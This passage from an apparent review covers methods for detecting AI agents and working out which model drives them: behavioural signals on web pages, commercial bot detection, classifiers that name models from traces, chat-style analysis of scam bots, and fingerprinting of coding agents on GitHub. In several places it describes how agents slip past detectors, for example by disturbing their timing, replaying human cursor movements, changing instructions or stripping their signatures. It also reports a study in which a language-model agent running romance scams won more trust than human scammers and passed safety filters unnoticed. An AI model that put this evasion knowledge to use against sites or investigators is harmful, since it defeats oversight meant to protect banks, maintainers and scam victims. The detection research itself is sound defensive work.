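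The agents also differed. Wang and colleagues tested Claude as a browser extension and ChatGPT Agent as a hosted product, while the Claude agent in MARK used Anthropic's computer-use tool. The teams' measurement methods can't explain the differences in typing. In MARK, Claude and ChatGPT entered text one character at a time, with around 40 to 70 keydowns. In FP-Agent, Claude normally set the value directly and ChatGPT Agent pasted. Skyvern submitted text with almost no keydowns in MARK, but in FP-Agent it typed at least the last 20 characters of a long text.

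So the mouse results probably don't conflict, although some agents in MARK may have moved the pointer continuously. Counting the mousemove events between successive clicks in MARK's logs would settle it. The differences in typing are more of a practical problem because, as with the network signals, a bank that had trained a classifier on labelled traces of one version of Claude might well miss another.

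### An unfamiliar page and a short visit

Wang and colleagues also trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third. F1 fell sharply when it had only behaviour to go on:

| Task left out of training | Behaviour | Behaviour and browser attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |

The tasks required different actions, and booking a flight involved kinds of form-filling that did not occur in the shop or forum tasks used to train the classifier. Using a bank's payment page would also differ from those training tasks.

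Wang and colleagues take the right-hand column as a sign that browser attributes make the method robust. But their agents ran on the same machines in every task, and the students used their own systems throughout, so the training data probably included nearly every computer in the test. It would not include a new bank customer's computer. A bank that wanted results like those in the first experiment would have to run the known agents through its own pages and collect new data whenever the pages changed much.

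The scores may understate how well the method separates agents from people, because F1 falls when the classifier mistakes Claude for Comet as well as when it mistakes Claude for a person. Wang and colleagues expect some differences between agents and people, such as agents' lack of continuous mouse movement, to hold for other agents, but they did not test this.

To find out how long a site must watch before it can decide, they cut the recordings off at intervals from 5 seconds to 3 minutes after the visitor's first action. The score from behaviour alone stopped improving after about three minutes. Most agents needed about that long to finish a task, so for many visits the answer would come too late to stop anything. With browser attributes added, the score levelled off after about one minute. A site can check the attributes immediately, but the one-minute figure again depends on the classifier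 having seen the machine before.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also compared FP-Agent with bot protection from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web. They turned on two of its free controls, one with rules for particular AI crawlers and assistants and one that blocks AI bots in general, and had all seven agents do the tasks. Cloudflare blocked only Manus completely.

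Cloudflare probably recognised Manus because Manus identifies itself, as Cloudflare lists it in its directory of verified bots. Cloudflare's controls also stopped some requests connected with Claude and Comet, but these came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, and the agents in the researchers' own browsers kept working. Cloudflare also blocked some of ChatGPT Agent's requests, but the agent still completed the tasks.

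The comparison shows that a site relying on the free controls will miss most of these agents. It is much weaker evidence that FP-Agent is the better detector, because FP-Agent had trained on these seven agents doing these three tasks on this website and Cloudflare had not. Cloudflare also describes its free tier as detecting simple bots from cloud hosting providers and headless browsers, while five of the seven agents ran in browsers on the researchers' own computers. According to Cloudflare, the Business plan, which the researchers did not test, is meant to detect many sophisticated bots as well and includes JavaScript Detections.

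About two months after the FP-Agent paper came out, Cloudflare began releasing Precursor, which works more like FP-Agent. The rollout to all customers began on 13 July 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026), but Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, describe Precursor as a feature of the company's Enterprise Bot Management. Cloudflare adds a script to each page as it passes through the company's network. The script records pointer movements, changes of focus and the rhythm of typing, but not which keys the visitor presses, and sends the data back at regular intervals. Cloudflare then checks whether the signals fit together, for example whether key presses occur only while a text field is selected. The results accumulate over the session, so a bot can't start afresh by reloading the page. Cloudflare's documentation, *Precursor*,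 recommends that customers switch off JavaScript Detections, which runs only once.

Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 sites in one 24-hour period. They found that suspicious behaviour often began mid-session, and that sessions often passed from a person to an agent and back. This fits Oscilar's figures on sessions that change hands, and it counts against FP-Agent's design, which gives each session a single label. But Lee and Elmore work for Cloudflare, and they give no error rates, so it is hard to know how many agents Precursor misses or how many people it wrongly flags.

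### When a detector knows only humans and bots

Most commercial detectors were built to separate people from conventional bots. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) examined how such detectors classify an AI agent. They trained four classifiers on 5,000 samples of people and bots, then tested them on 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright.

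A small neural network misclassified 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, misclassified 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, misclassified 30.0%. XGBoost classified every agent session as a bot.

The researchers then retrained with three labels: human, bot and agent. They ran three types of classifier ten times each, with different random samples, and the F1 score for agents was 1.000 in all 30 runs.

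Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a detector with only two labels can't represent a web visited by people, conventional bots and AI agents. But their fix both added a third label and gave the classifiers their first examples of agents. They acknowledge that a two-label detector would catch agents if it were trained on agents labelled as bots, so the improvement in detection came from the examples. The third label is useful because a site may want to admit a customer's assistant while blocking a conventional bot. The examples came from one model and one harness, so the detector could still miss agents from unfamiliar products.

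### The signal comes from browser automation

The Munich team had expected to recognize agents by their pauses to think followed by bursts of action, and designed four features to capture this rhythm. They then removed features one at a time to see which ones the detector needed, and it still caught every agent without any of the four.

The detector needed only two features, the rate of mousemove events and the variation in how long the mouse button stays down, to catch every agent without flagging any person or bot as one. A person moving a mouse produces a steady stream of events and holds the button down for a slightly different time on each click. Playwright sends commands to the browser instead, so it produces few mousemove events, almost identical clicks and no scroll-wheel events. The detector still caught all 524 sessions when the researchers had agents replay cursor movements recorded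 from real people, because the other events remained unlike a person's.

The detector therefore recognises browser automation, and it would probably also flag an ordinary Playwright test script that used no language model. The study couldn't check this because it generated its 5,000 bots by drawing feature values from statistical distributions instead of running real programs. The detector might also miss agents that control the computer without browser automation, which the study did not test.

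Another doubt concerns the human data, which came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, using only the mouse. None of these people typed or scrolled, so a classifier might have learned to tell CAPTCHAs from other web tasks rather than people from agents. Choudhary and colleagues removed the features most closely tied to the task, such as typing speed, and the F1 score for agents stayed at 1.000. But they kept the rate of mousemove events, which is probably higher when someone solves a mouse puzzle than when they read a bank statement.

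### A detector that flags everyone

Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of behavioural features that would catch every agent, including the disguised ones. They trained 9,401 classifiers, one for every combination of up to five of their 17 features. One classifier caught every agent using only the straightness of the cursor's path.

It had done so by labelling every session an agent. Its recall for agents was perfect, but its precision was 0.33 because only a third of the balanced test set were agents. The F1 score was 0.50 for agents and zero for both people and bots, which gives a macro F1 of 0.17. Its AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

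An automated search can easily select such a detector. In a separate procedure, the researchers added features one by one and scored each set on the share of agents it caught, with macro F1 given a hundredth of the weight. The procedure selected only the straightness feature. Anyone offered a detector that catches 100% of agents should ask how many people it flags.

### People who behave like agents

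People who do very little on a page are easy to mistake for agents. Akamai trained a transformer on short sequences of mouse events, because an agent may produce too few events for methods that need a long recording. Agents typically moved the pointer straight to a target and clicked, with gaps of two to three seconds between actions while the model worked. Akamai reports that the people its system wrongly flagged had mostly opened a page, clicked one link and left. A customer who logs in to check a balance behaves similarly.

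Paste events could also cause people to be mistaken for agents. They were the most useful feature in FP-Agent, but people also paste account numbers, and a password manager can fill in a login form without any keystrokes. The students' tasks didn't include logins or stored passwords, so the study can't show how often this would happen.

Customers on phones don't use a mouse, so a bank would need a separate classifier for them. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026) compared people with agents that operate phone apps and found similar signs of automation. The agents swiped in straight lines, while people's swipes were curved. The agents' taps had almost no duration, compared with 50 to 100 ms for people's. One agent typically waited 5 to 10 seconds between actions, and another waited 50 to 80 seconds. The comparison was preliminary, but it suggests that phone agents can be identified by the software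 that produces their touches, much as agents in a desktop browser can be identified by Playwright.

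## Working out which model drives an agent

A bank that recognises a visitor as Browser Use still doesn't know which model is choosing the clicks, because users can run Browser Use with a model of their choice. The bank may want to know because the model affects, for example, whether the agent checks its own work and how it reacts to misleading text on a page.

### Questioning the model

Active querying is the older approach. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) sends about eight prompts to an application and passes the replies to a classifier. It distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, even though applications add their own hidden instructions and models answer with some randomness.

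Asking a model for its name is unreliable. In tests, several open models answered that they were ChatGPT, and one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models gave its name as GPT-4. Questions like "How large was your training set?" work better. The answers are usually made up, but they differ between model versions.

LLMmap needs written replies, which a login page cannot get from a visitor. Other researchers identify models from their prose, but a payment form collects hardly any, so the bank has to work from what the agent does on the page.

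### Why models behave differently on the same page

If two agents use the same harness and instructions on the same shopping page but run on different models, their pauses will probably differ, because the harness can't act until the model replies. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed two agents on 39 desktop computer tasks. Calls to the large models that planned and checked each step took at least 76% of the time in every type of application tested, while taking screenshots and carrying out actions took 1–3% on average. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sends the model the history of its earlier steps each time. The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, which are now old, so the proportions may have changed, but the gap between two clicks is still likely to depend mostly on the model and the computers it runs on.

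Models also choose different actions. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Tsinghua University researchers gave coding agents in the same harness the same small bug to fix. DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the edited file before replying, and MiniMax M3 looked at where the code was used and ran the tests. Shopping agents differ in what they buy. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating made 14 of 17 models more likely to choose a product, by between 30 and 80 percentage points. Price had more effect on Llama 4 Maverick, which favoured the cheaper product by 93 points.

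The model driving an agent affects where it clicks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes models that all preferred products in the top row of a shop page but favoured different columns.

Some harnesses also let the model choose exactly where to click. Midscene, an open-source harness that works from screenshots, can ask the model for the corners of a box around the target button and click the centre of the box. *Why Does Midscene Split Locate and Action into Two Steps?* (Lin, 2026) reports that the model's estimate is usually good enough for buttons wider than 80 pixels, but often misses by 20 to 50 pixels on medium-sized ones and may hit the wrong element when the button is small. Midscene can also make a separate, more careful request to find the element.

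### Turning a visit into a classification problem

In May 2026 William Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a website could use such differences to identify the model. Their Oxford study, *Known By Their Actions*, records each visit with a script in the page. A trace is the sequence of events in the order they happened:

E = (e₁, e₂, …, e_T)

Each event eᵢ has a time tᵢ and a type, and some also have a web address, a scroll depth or a position on the screen. The interval between one event and the next is Δᵢ = tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ.

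A function φ summarises the trace as 41 numbers. The classifier f then has to use those numbers to pick one model from a list of K:

f(φ(E)) ∈ {1, 2, …, K}

Suppose an agent clicks at 0, 4, 8, 14 and 20 seconds, so the intervals between clicks are 4, 4, 6 and 6 seconds. One feature is the mean interval, 5 seconds. Another is the mean of the second half of the intervals divided by the mean of the first half, here 6/4 = 1.5, which shows the agent slowing down as its history grows. Other features count each type of event, or measure how far the agent scrolls, how many of its clicks are on links, and how widely its clicks spread across the screen. None of them measures how far a click lands from the centre of a button, so small misses like those Lin describes probably matter less than the choice of what to click.

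Lugoloobi and colleagues ran 14 models in Midscene. They ran five through commercial services (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite) and nine open models on their own servers. On the live Wikipedia site, the agents answered questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA and FRAMES, and on the live Amazon site they looked for products that matched descriptions from WebShop and DeepShop. Every agent had the same browser window size and at most five minutes per task. The study assumes that the site already knows the visitor is an agent, so the data contain no people or conventional bots.

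The researchers trained five kinds of classifier: a random forest, XGBoost, two versions of logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), and an LSTM, a neural network that reads the events in order. XGBoost had the highest macro F1 on all four sets of tasks. The others averaged between 0.64 and 0.71 across the four sets.

### How often the classifier is right

The study's abstract gives an F1 of up to 96%. That figure is for one model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions, and it isn't quite the highest in the results. These are XGBoost's F1 scores for half of the models:

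| Model | 2WikiMultiHopQA | FRAMES | WebShop | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| All 14 models (macro F1) | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

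The average score over all models and tasks is about 0.75, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing among 14 models. The worst result is 0.45, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on WebShop. But nearly all of the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and the four models from those families average only about 0.71. A bank would also have to consider more than 14 models, and F1 fell steadily from about 0.97 with two models as more were added.

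Identifying only a model's family is hardly more reliable than identifying the exact model. When the researchers grouped the models into ten families and asked only for the family, the scores rose by one to three points. Most of the mistakes must therefore have been between families, such as taking a Gemini model for a GLM one. A bank that doubts the classifier's answer of "Claude Opus 4.6" can't safely assume that the model is even a Claude.

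How easily a model could be identified had little to do with how well it did the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the FRAMES questions correctly, but the F1 for identifying it there was 0.69. UI-TARS, a small open model specialised in operating screens, answered 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 of 0.90. The researchers conclude that an agent's behavioural identity is separate from its ability. This may overstate the method's success with UI-TARS, which finished only 10 of the 75 questions within its limit of 40 turns. Part of its fingerprint may be the way it gets stuck, which a better version would lose.

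The classifier relied most on timing features, so, as in the network studies, it may have recognised the computers running the model rather than the model itself. To check, the researchers ran three open models on two inference engines, the programs that run a model on a server. A classifier trained on one engine and tested on the other scored 0.83 to 0.84. Using only the content of the actions, it still scored 0.70 to 0.73, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

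So the engine matters little, and some of the fingerprint comes from the models' choices. But the researchers did not vary the graphics processors or server locations. They also collected the main set of traces in about three days, so the data can't show whether GPT-5.4 keeps the same rhythm when OpenAI's servers are busy or after OpenAI moves it to faster chips.

### How much of the visit the classifier needs

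The scores above are for complete traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested the trained classifier on only the beginning of each visit. Averaged over the four sets of tasks, macro F1 was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. After 10 events, only two or three of the 14 models had an F1 of at least 0.5.

Each key press counts as an event, so an agent that types a username and password one key at a time could use up its first 10 events before making any choice that helps identify the model. A bank would therefore know little about the model at login. It might know more after a long session, but a session spent only paying a bill may never reach 100 events.

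### A different harness

To test whether the fingerprint depends only on the model, the researchers reran six of the models in Browser Use. They trained classifiers on traces from one harness or both, then tested them on each harness separately. With six models, random guessing would score about 0.17.

| Tasks | Harness in training | Macro F1 on Midscene | Macro F1 on Browser Use |
|---|---|---|---|
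| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Midscene | 0.812 | 0.099 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Browser Use | 0.104 | 0.795 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Both | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| WebShop | Midscene | 0.827 | 0.164 |
| WebShop | Browser Use | 0.214 | 0.807 |
| WebShop | Both | 0.808 | 0.738 |

A classifier trained on traces from one harness failed on the other. Training it on traces from both brought its score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81.

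This makes sense given how the two harnesses work. In Midscene the model can supply a click's coordinates, whereas in Browser Use it picks an element by its index number, according to Browser Use's *Available Tools*. The software then has to locate that element on the screen, so the model has less influence over the exact position. The harnesses also send the model different prompts and do different work between its replies, which changes the pauses. A classifier that has learned that Claude is slow in Midscene may mistake any slow agent in Browser Use for Claude.

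Coding agents show a similar effect. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) turned recordings of coding agents into sequences of actions, such as reading a file or running a test, and compared how often each pattern occurred. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents have identical habits and 1 when they have none in common. The same model in two harnesses differed by 0.533, about as much as successive generations of one model family (0.518). But Claude 3.5 was the only model recorded in two harnesses, and one of them, Agentless, took the same 13 steps on every task. Two harnesses that both leave the decisions to the model would presumably differ less.

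Classifiers also do worse when the website changes. One trained on both sets of Amazon tasks scored 0.26 on Wikipedia, and one trained on both sets of Wikipedia tasks scored 0.30 on Amazon. Even on the same site, moving from one set of tasks to the other reduced macro F1 to between 0.41 and 0.56, while training on both sets brought it back to at least 0.71. Qwen3.5-27B was among the easiest models to identify within either set of Wikipedia questions, but its F1 was at most 0.02 when XGBoost was trained on one set and tested on the other. Such a large drop seems more likely to come from a change in conditions, perhaps in how fast the researchers' servers were running the model, than from a change in the model's habits, though this is only a guess.

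To identify models, as with products, a bank would have to collect labelled traces on its own pages, a step called enrolment. The work is manageable. Lugoloobi and colleagues spent $2,890 on commercial models for their main data, needed less than a third of the traces to approach their best scores, and could retrain XGBoost in about three seconds. A system like FP-Agent could first identify the product, and the bank could then apply a model classifier trained on that product's harness.

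This would work for Browser Use, which the bank can run with every model on its list, but not for a closed product whose maker chooses the model. The bank can record what the closed product does today, but it can't run the product with a different model, so it can't tell which habits come from the product and which from the model. If the maker switched models, the bank might notice that the traces looked different but could not identify the new model.

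### Agents that change their behaviour

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested how well the classifier held up when agents behaved differently from those in the training data. When the researchers disturbed the timing of the actions, F1 fell sharply, and larger disturbances lowered it further. Once they retrained the classifier on disturbed traces, it recovered most of its accuracy by relying more on what the agents did than on when they did it.

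Changing the agents' browsing instructions had a similar effect. Macro F1 fell from 0.917 to 0.443, and retraining on traces made under the new instructions raised it to 0.955. A classifier trained on traces from both sets of instructions scored 0.889 on the old instructions and 0.910 on the new ones.

The instruction test covered only four open models (Gemma-4-26B, GLM-4.6V, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-VL-30B), doing WebShop tasks in Browser Use. It included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which might follow the instructions more closely or less closely. The recovery also depended on labelled traces of agents that had changed in the same way. The researchers had these traces because they made the changes themselves, but a bank would often not know what an operator had changed.

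### Models the classifier has never seen

All of these scores come from closed-set tests. For an open-set test, Lugoloobi and colleagues left each of the 14 models out of the training data in turn and measured how well the classifier could separate that model's traces from those of the other 13. The AUROC ranged from 0.38 to 0.84, depending on the model left out. The lowest score is worse than guessing (0.5) because the classifier tended to rate the left-out model's traces as more similar to its training data than traces from the models it had trained on.

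The model that is easiest to identify when it is in the training data can be the hardest to recognise as unknown when it is missing. For example, a simple classifier might use only the pause between clicks. If it is trained on model A, which pauses for about 4 seconds, and model B, which pauses for about 8, it will set a threshold at 6 seconds and be more confident the further a session is from that threshold. Model C pauses for about 20 seconds. If C is in the training data, the classifier will hardly ever mistake it for another model. If C is missing, the classifier will label it as B with more confidence than it has in B's own sessions, because 20 seconds is much further above the threshold than 8. XGBoost uses many thresholds, but it too assigns everything beyond the last one to a model it was trained on.

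A detector can avoid this mistake by also checking how far a session lies from every example it has seen. LIDAR, the system described in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, does this for people who run a coding harness on their own computer and suspect that the service behind it is supplying a different model from the one advertised. LIDAR gives the agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one version, for example, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again or looks for the cause. A website couldn't set its visitors such tasks, but the experiment shows how well open-set identification can work under good conditions.

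The Tsinghua researchers tested 24 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in three harnesses, with separate reference data for each harness. When every model was on the list of candidates, LIDAR identified the right one 91% to 99% of the time. For the open-set test, the researchers put 16 models on the list, gave the detector four others as examples of unlisted models, and tested it on the 16 listed models and the last four unlisted ones. LIDAR accepted and correctly identified 71% to 76% of the samples from listed models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of those from unlisted ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares it got right in the two groups, was about 80%.

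They ran the same tests on LLMmap. It named the right model 45% to 57% of the time when every model was on the list, and it wrongly accepted 90% to 100% of the samples from unlisted models. The comparison on unlisted models is somewhat unfair because LLMmap's detector did not get the four practice models. The researchers also had to adapt LLMmap, which was designed for direct conversation, to work through a coding harness, whose own instructions and tools shape the replies. Still, the drop from over 95% is large enough to suggest that a method developed for chatbots can't simply be carried over to agents.

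LIDAR's four test models were unlisted versions from families already on the list (GPT, Claude, Qwen and GLM). Auditors will most often meet new versions of known families, but four models are too few to predict how the detector would handle the next release. Setting its threshold also involves a trade-off between rejecting unlisted models and accepting listed ones. In one configuration, the researchers cut wrongly accepted samples to 2.5%, but the share of listed models that LIDAR correctly named and accepted fell to 59%.

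## Identifying agents from the text and code they leave

Some people see only what an agent writes. Someone who gets a friendly WhatsApp message from a stranger can't record the stranger's connection or mouse movements, and an open-source maintainer may see only a proposed change and a short description of it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared a language-model agent with human operators in a week-long study of romance scams. Participants trusted the agent more than the human operators and complied with its requests more often, and popular safety filters detected none of the scam dialogues.

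### Naming the model from ordinary conversation

LLMmap identifies models by asking them unusual questions, which a scammer might notice. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested whether everyday conversation could identify them instead. A small Qwen model chatted with six models, including a copy of itself, about 70 topics, such as booking a hotel or persuading a friend to join a gym. Each of the six ran under 40 different system prompts, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. This produced 240,000 labelled conversations.

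One classifier counts words and short strings of characters, and measures stylistic features such as comma frequency and sentence length. It identified the right model 98% of the time from a few turns of conversation. It could also distinguish the two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, mislabelling 5% of the smaller model's conversations as the larger model's.

This was a closed-set test with six models, most of them small and none a Claude or Gemini model. The training data probably also covered the same topics and instructions as the test. A scammer could be using any of dozens of models, and accuracy may well fall as the number of candidate models grows, as it did when Lugoloobi and colleagues identified models from their behaviour on web pages.

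### Matching hidden instructions

Investigators often care less about which model an account uses, since millions of people may use the same one, than about whether two accounts belong to the same operation. White and colleagues treat shared instructions as a sign that they do. If investigators already have the sets of instructions an account might be using, they can train a classifier to recognise each set. The classifier chose correctly between two sets 78% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, and among 20 sets 20% to 55% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. But it needed about 1,000 labelled conversations for each combination of model and instructions, which investigators would not have for a scammer's chatbot.

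The researchers therefore trained another classifier to compare two conversations. It reads the chatbot's side of both and scores how likely they are to come from the same model with the same instructions. They trained it on 15 sets of instructions, each describing a manner such as "concise" or "cheerful", and tested it on five others. Its AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.590 for counting shared words.

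The test was hard because the non-matching pairs came from the same model talking about the same topic. But it used roles that are easy to tell apart, such as a motivational coach and a diplomat, whereas two romance scammers have probably given their chatbots much the same instructions. In the earlier experiment with known instructions, accuracy fell below 80% when the classifier had to distinguish a set of instructions from a paraphrase of it.

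### Why pooling conversations helps

When an investigator has one conversation with each of two accounts, White and colleagues' classifier recognises 75% of true matches but also reports a match for about 39% of pairs that don't match, so a single positive result is only weak evidence of a match.

If she has 50 conversations with each account, she can compare them in 50 pairs and count the votes for a match. Two accounts with the same instructions should get about 37 or 38 votes, and two with different instructions about 19 or 20. Chance would typically shift either total by about three votes, so the two totals should rarely overlap.

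In the experiment, pooling 50 conversations raised the AUROC to 0.943. This is a large improvement, but the AUROC would be above 0.99 if the 50 errors were independent. Some errors repeat because two sets of instructions can make a model talk in nearly the same way, and then most of the 50 comparisons go wrong together. With a majority vote, the classifier caught 99% of the true matches but also reported a match for about 41% of the non-matches (calculated from its recall and balanced accuracy), a false positive rate no better than with one conversation.

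The gain comes from requiring more votes. When the researchers required 36 of the 50, the classifier caught 76% of the true matches with a false positive rate of 7.3%. A single comparison caught only 37%, with a false positive rate of 9.5%. An appendix table in the paper reports 96% caught with a false positive rate below 5%, but it also reports better results for a single comparison. White and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the first set of figures is safer to rely on.

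The researchers suggest that three to five conversations is a realistic number when investigating scammers, and 50 when checking whether a busy commercial service has quietly changed its model. The AUROC was 0.78 with three conversations and 0.82 with five.

White and colleagues also tried the classifier on real chatbots. They held 50 conversations with each of five airlines' customer-service assistants, then removed the airlines' names, changed the destinations and dropped the opening messages. The AUROC was 0.867, or 0.927 with pooling. The five assistants probably use different models as well as different instructions, which would make them easier to tell apart than one model given two sets of instructions.

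The scam data came from a project in which a simulated victim talks to suspected scammers. The classifier had to separate 471 pairs of conversations with the same account from 471 pairs with different accounts. Its AUROC was 0.96, largely because scammers reused whole messages, and fell to 0.81 once the researchers removed the repeats (the paper's introduction gives 0.87). The labels show whether two conversations came from the same account, not whether they came from the same instructions. If one gang ran two accounts, the test would have counted a correct link between them as an error. Some of the senders may also have been people working from a script.

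### What a match would tell an investigator

A bank's fraud team might collect scam chats forwarded by customers. If two chats match, the team has reason to investigate them together and to warn one customer about what the other was asked to do next. Identifying the model that wrote the chats might also suggest which company to ask for account records, unless the scammers run an open model on their own machines.

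A match would not identify the operator. Two separate gangs might match because gangs can copy or sell instructions, and one gang might use several sets of instructions that don't match each other. Comparing every account with every other would also produce many false matches. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, and at a false positive rate of 7.3%, up to about 36,000 of them would match wrongly.

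The method could also expose people who have done nothing wrong, since a personal assistant may have unusual instructions that reveal its owner. White and colleagues want investigators to use it only on public commercial services and large malicious operations.

### Five coding agents on GitHub

Developers on GitHub propose changes through pull requests, which have a title, a description and one or more commits (saved changes, each with a short message). Many developers submit agent-written code under their own names. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained an XGBoost classifier to identify which of five agents had produced each of 33,580 pull requests. The classifier used 41 features of the commit messages, the description, the code and the time of submission.

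The classifier's F1 score was 97.2%, but this is an average weighted by each agent's number of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex supplied 65% of them and was easy to recognise. Claude Code supplied only 458, and the classifier missed 43% of those. The macro F1, which weights all agents equally, was about 89%.

The labels came from AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests. Li, Zhang and Hassan built it by searching GitHub for signs that the agents leave (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025), so every agent in the data had announced itself in some way. The result for Claude Code was partly circular, because the classifier's features summarised text that included the line that supplied the label.

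Seven months later, in *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), the same author removed these signs from the same pull requests, along with standard templates, links to the tools and agents' names. The table gives the F1 scores. The last two columns come from a newer classifier that reads only the descriptions and commit messages.

| Agent | Sign behind the label | January study | Signs kept | Signs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
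| Codex | Branch name | 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | Branch name and account | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | Bot account | 0.94 | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | Branch name | 0.85 | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line | 0.67 | 0.717 | 0.446 |
| Macro F1 | | 0.89 | 0.894 | 0.803 |

Codex and Copilot hardly needed the signs, but Claude Code became much harder to identify.

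### The habits that gave agents away

In January, Ghaleb reported that the classifier recognised Codex mainly by its multi-line commit messages and Copilot by its long descriptions. Cursor stood out for bullet points and links, Devin for multi-line messages and changes spread across files, and Claude Code for its many conditional statements and comments.

The August study corrected several of these findings. The January rankings measured how much the classifier relied on a feature, not whether the agent scored high or low on it. Codex in fact stood out for its short commit messages, with a median of 35 characters, and Cursor used fewer bullet points than the others. Lines naming the agent had also distorted the counts by turning one-line messages into multi-line ones. Once Ghaleb removed these lines, the share of Devin's messages with several lines fell from 84% to 28%.

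Other habits still distinguished the agents. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit titled "Initial plan". Claude Code wrote the longest commit messages, usually a summary followed by bullet points.

A classifier given only the code identified agents poorly, with an F1 of 0.589, compared with 0.890 for one given only the text. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports high accuracy in naming the model from code alone, but it covers programs that models wrote for a test dataset. An agent that edits an existing project probably has to follow the project's style. Ghaleb's classifier also used only the first 4,000 characters of added code, so it may have missed some identifying features.

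### Whether this works on undeclared agents

A method that identifies agents after their declarations are deleted may work less well on agents that never declared themselves, because a developer who switches off the declaration may also rewrite the description or tell the agent to follow the project's style. Some habits, such as Copilot's "Initial plan", come from how a hosted product works and may disappear in a different version.

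The best evidence that the method carries over comes from pull requests that AIDev labels as human. Ghaleb trained a classifier to separate these from the agents' pull requests, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced sample. Of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human, 334 (5%) contained explicit signs of an AI tool. The classifier had no access to those signs, yet they appeared in 39% of the human-labelled pull requests that it scored as more than 90% likely to be an agent's. It can evidently recognise some agent work submitted from people's own accounts. But these developers had left the signs in, and the study can't show how much agent work without them the classifier missed.

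*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more realistic test on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. The researchers removed the agents' signatures, then trained detectors to separate human commits from those of five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules). The best detector had an AUROC of 0.859. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, scored about 0.80 when asked to judge a smaller sample of the commits.

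Agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so these scores mean low precision. Out of 1,000 commits, about 59 would be from agents. The best detector would flag 88, of which 29 would be from agents and 59 from people, a precision of 33%. A maintainer could use it to decide which commits to review first, but not to accuse anyone of using an agent.

Most of the signal came from the length of commit messages. In a typical project, the median message had 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same project and month, the AUROC of their main detector fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing. Human commit messages have grown longer since 2021, and this signal will weaken if that continues.

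### Newer agents

The pull requests in Ghaleb's dataset date from December 2024 to July 2025. When the classifier trained on the earliest 70% and was tested on the rest, macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.749, and Claude Code's F1 fell to 0.43. Ghaleb also left each agent out of training in turn and measured how well the classifier could recognise it as unfamiliar, which gave an average AUROC of 0.837. Adding the missing agent from ten labelled examples, without retraining, gave a macro F1 of 0.674 across all five agents.

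Horikawa and colleagues got worse results with unfamiliar agents. A detector trained without Claude Code's commits reached an AUROC of 0.702 on them, and at the threshold chosen on the other agents it detected only 0.5% of them. Ghaleb's test was different because it involved separating one agent from other agents rather than from people.

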